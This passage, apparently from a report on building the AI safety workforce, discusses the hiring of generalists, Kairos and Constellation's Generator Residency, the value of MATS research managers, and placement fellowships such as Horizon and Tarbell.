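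One experienced hiring manager disagreed about managers, and would choose a MATS graduate who had become a research manager over an MBA graduate from a technology company. The reason given was that technical people can learn to manage more easily than managers can learn enough to set research priorities. A former civil servant agreed, having taught mathematics to non-technical staff at an effective altruist organisation until they all dropped out. These replies are persuasive for jobs that involve judging research, but they don't apply to a campaigner or a head of finance.

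Programmes have begun to cater to people who don't do research. By spring 2026, Kairos and Constellation counted about seven such fellowships, and they added the Generator Residency that summer. It ran from 15 June to 28 August at Constellation's offices in Berkeley, with room for 15 to 30 generalists. Residents received $6,000 a month, or about $15,000 in all, plus housing and travel. They spent the first few weeks proposing projects and meeting people in the field, then carried out one project with a budget and a mentor. Suggested projects included a fellowship for science communicators, a fund to share computing power, and hiring systems for small organisations. Some residents could continue for another three months.

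The Generator Residency aims to place a majority of the residents who want jobs within 12 months, so it can't be fairly judged until the summer of 2027. Placing half of 30 residents would mean 15 hires, while Kairos and Constellation had estimated that all existing programmes together led to only five to ten field-building hires a year. Employers say they struggle to find suitable generalists, so a resident who takes one of these jobs is less likely than a newly hired junior researcher to displace an equally good candidate.

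In an early account, one resident valued the summer but reported a fair amount of burnout. One participant had arrived well connected and ready for a major career change, but burned out quickly and returned to a more conventional path. Several residents were surprised by unclear expectations and poor follow-through from senior people. One resident's impressions can't show how common these problems were, but they are consistent with a shortage of good managers in the field.

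Generalists are also harder to train than researchers, because a beginner's mistakes can do more damage. A weak research project mostly wastes the mentor's time, but someone who mishandles payroll or a visa can harm a whole organisation, so employers are reluctant to take on inexperienced people. The residency avoids some of the risk by giving people projects of their own.

Research managers relieve the shortage of supervision more directly. MATS introduced support staff in winter 2022–23 to help fellows plan their work, partly because, it said at the time, fellows might not take every problem to a mentor who was also assessing them. A year later, the median mentor reported that research management increased their output by 10%, gave them four more productive hours, and was worth $3,000 to them. A manager who cost $120,000 a year would have to support 40 mentors for those benefits alone to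 cover her cost. She could support fewer if she also made the fellows better researchers, which is the main reason to employ her.

Experienced people from other professions could fill senior posts sooner than today's fellows, but they have more to lose by moving, perhaps including a partner's job. A short course may convince them that the work matters, but it can't create a post that uses what they already know. Yet when a group of researchers reported that AI safety lacked senior generalists, the organiser of a careers course was surprised, because the course attracted many accomplished professionals who wanted such jobs. Employers and these candidates may not be finding each other. If so, introductions would help more than further training.

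Placing people in government or other established institutions avoids several limits at once. The Horizon Fellowship does this for American policy work. Officials can supervise the fellows, and the fellowship pays for posts that an office might not otherwise have. The Tarbell Fellowship does much the same in journalism, paying fellows a stipend while they work in newsrooms. 80,000 Hours argues that this gives writers a new way to contribute instead of adding to the competition for existing jobs. Programmes like these could help even if every AI safety organisation were full, although fellows still need an employer to keep them on when the stipend ends.
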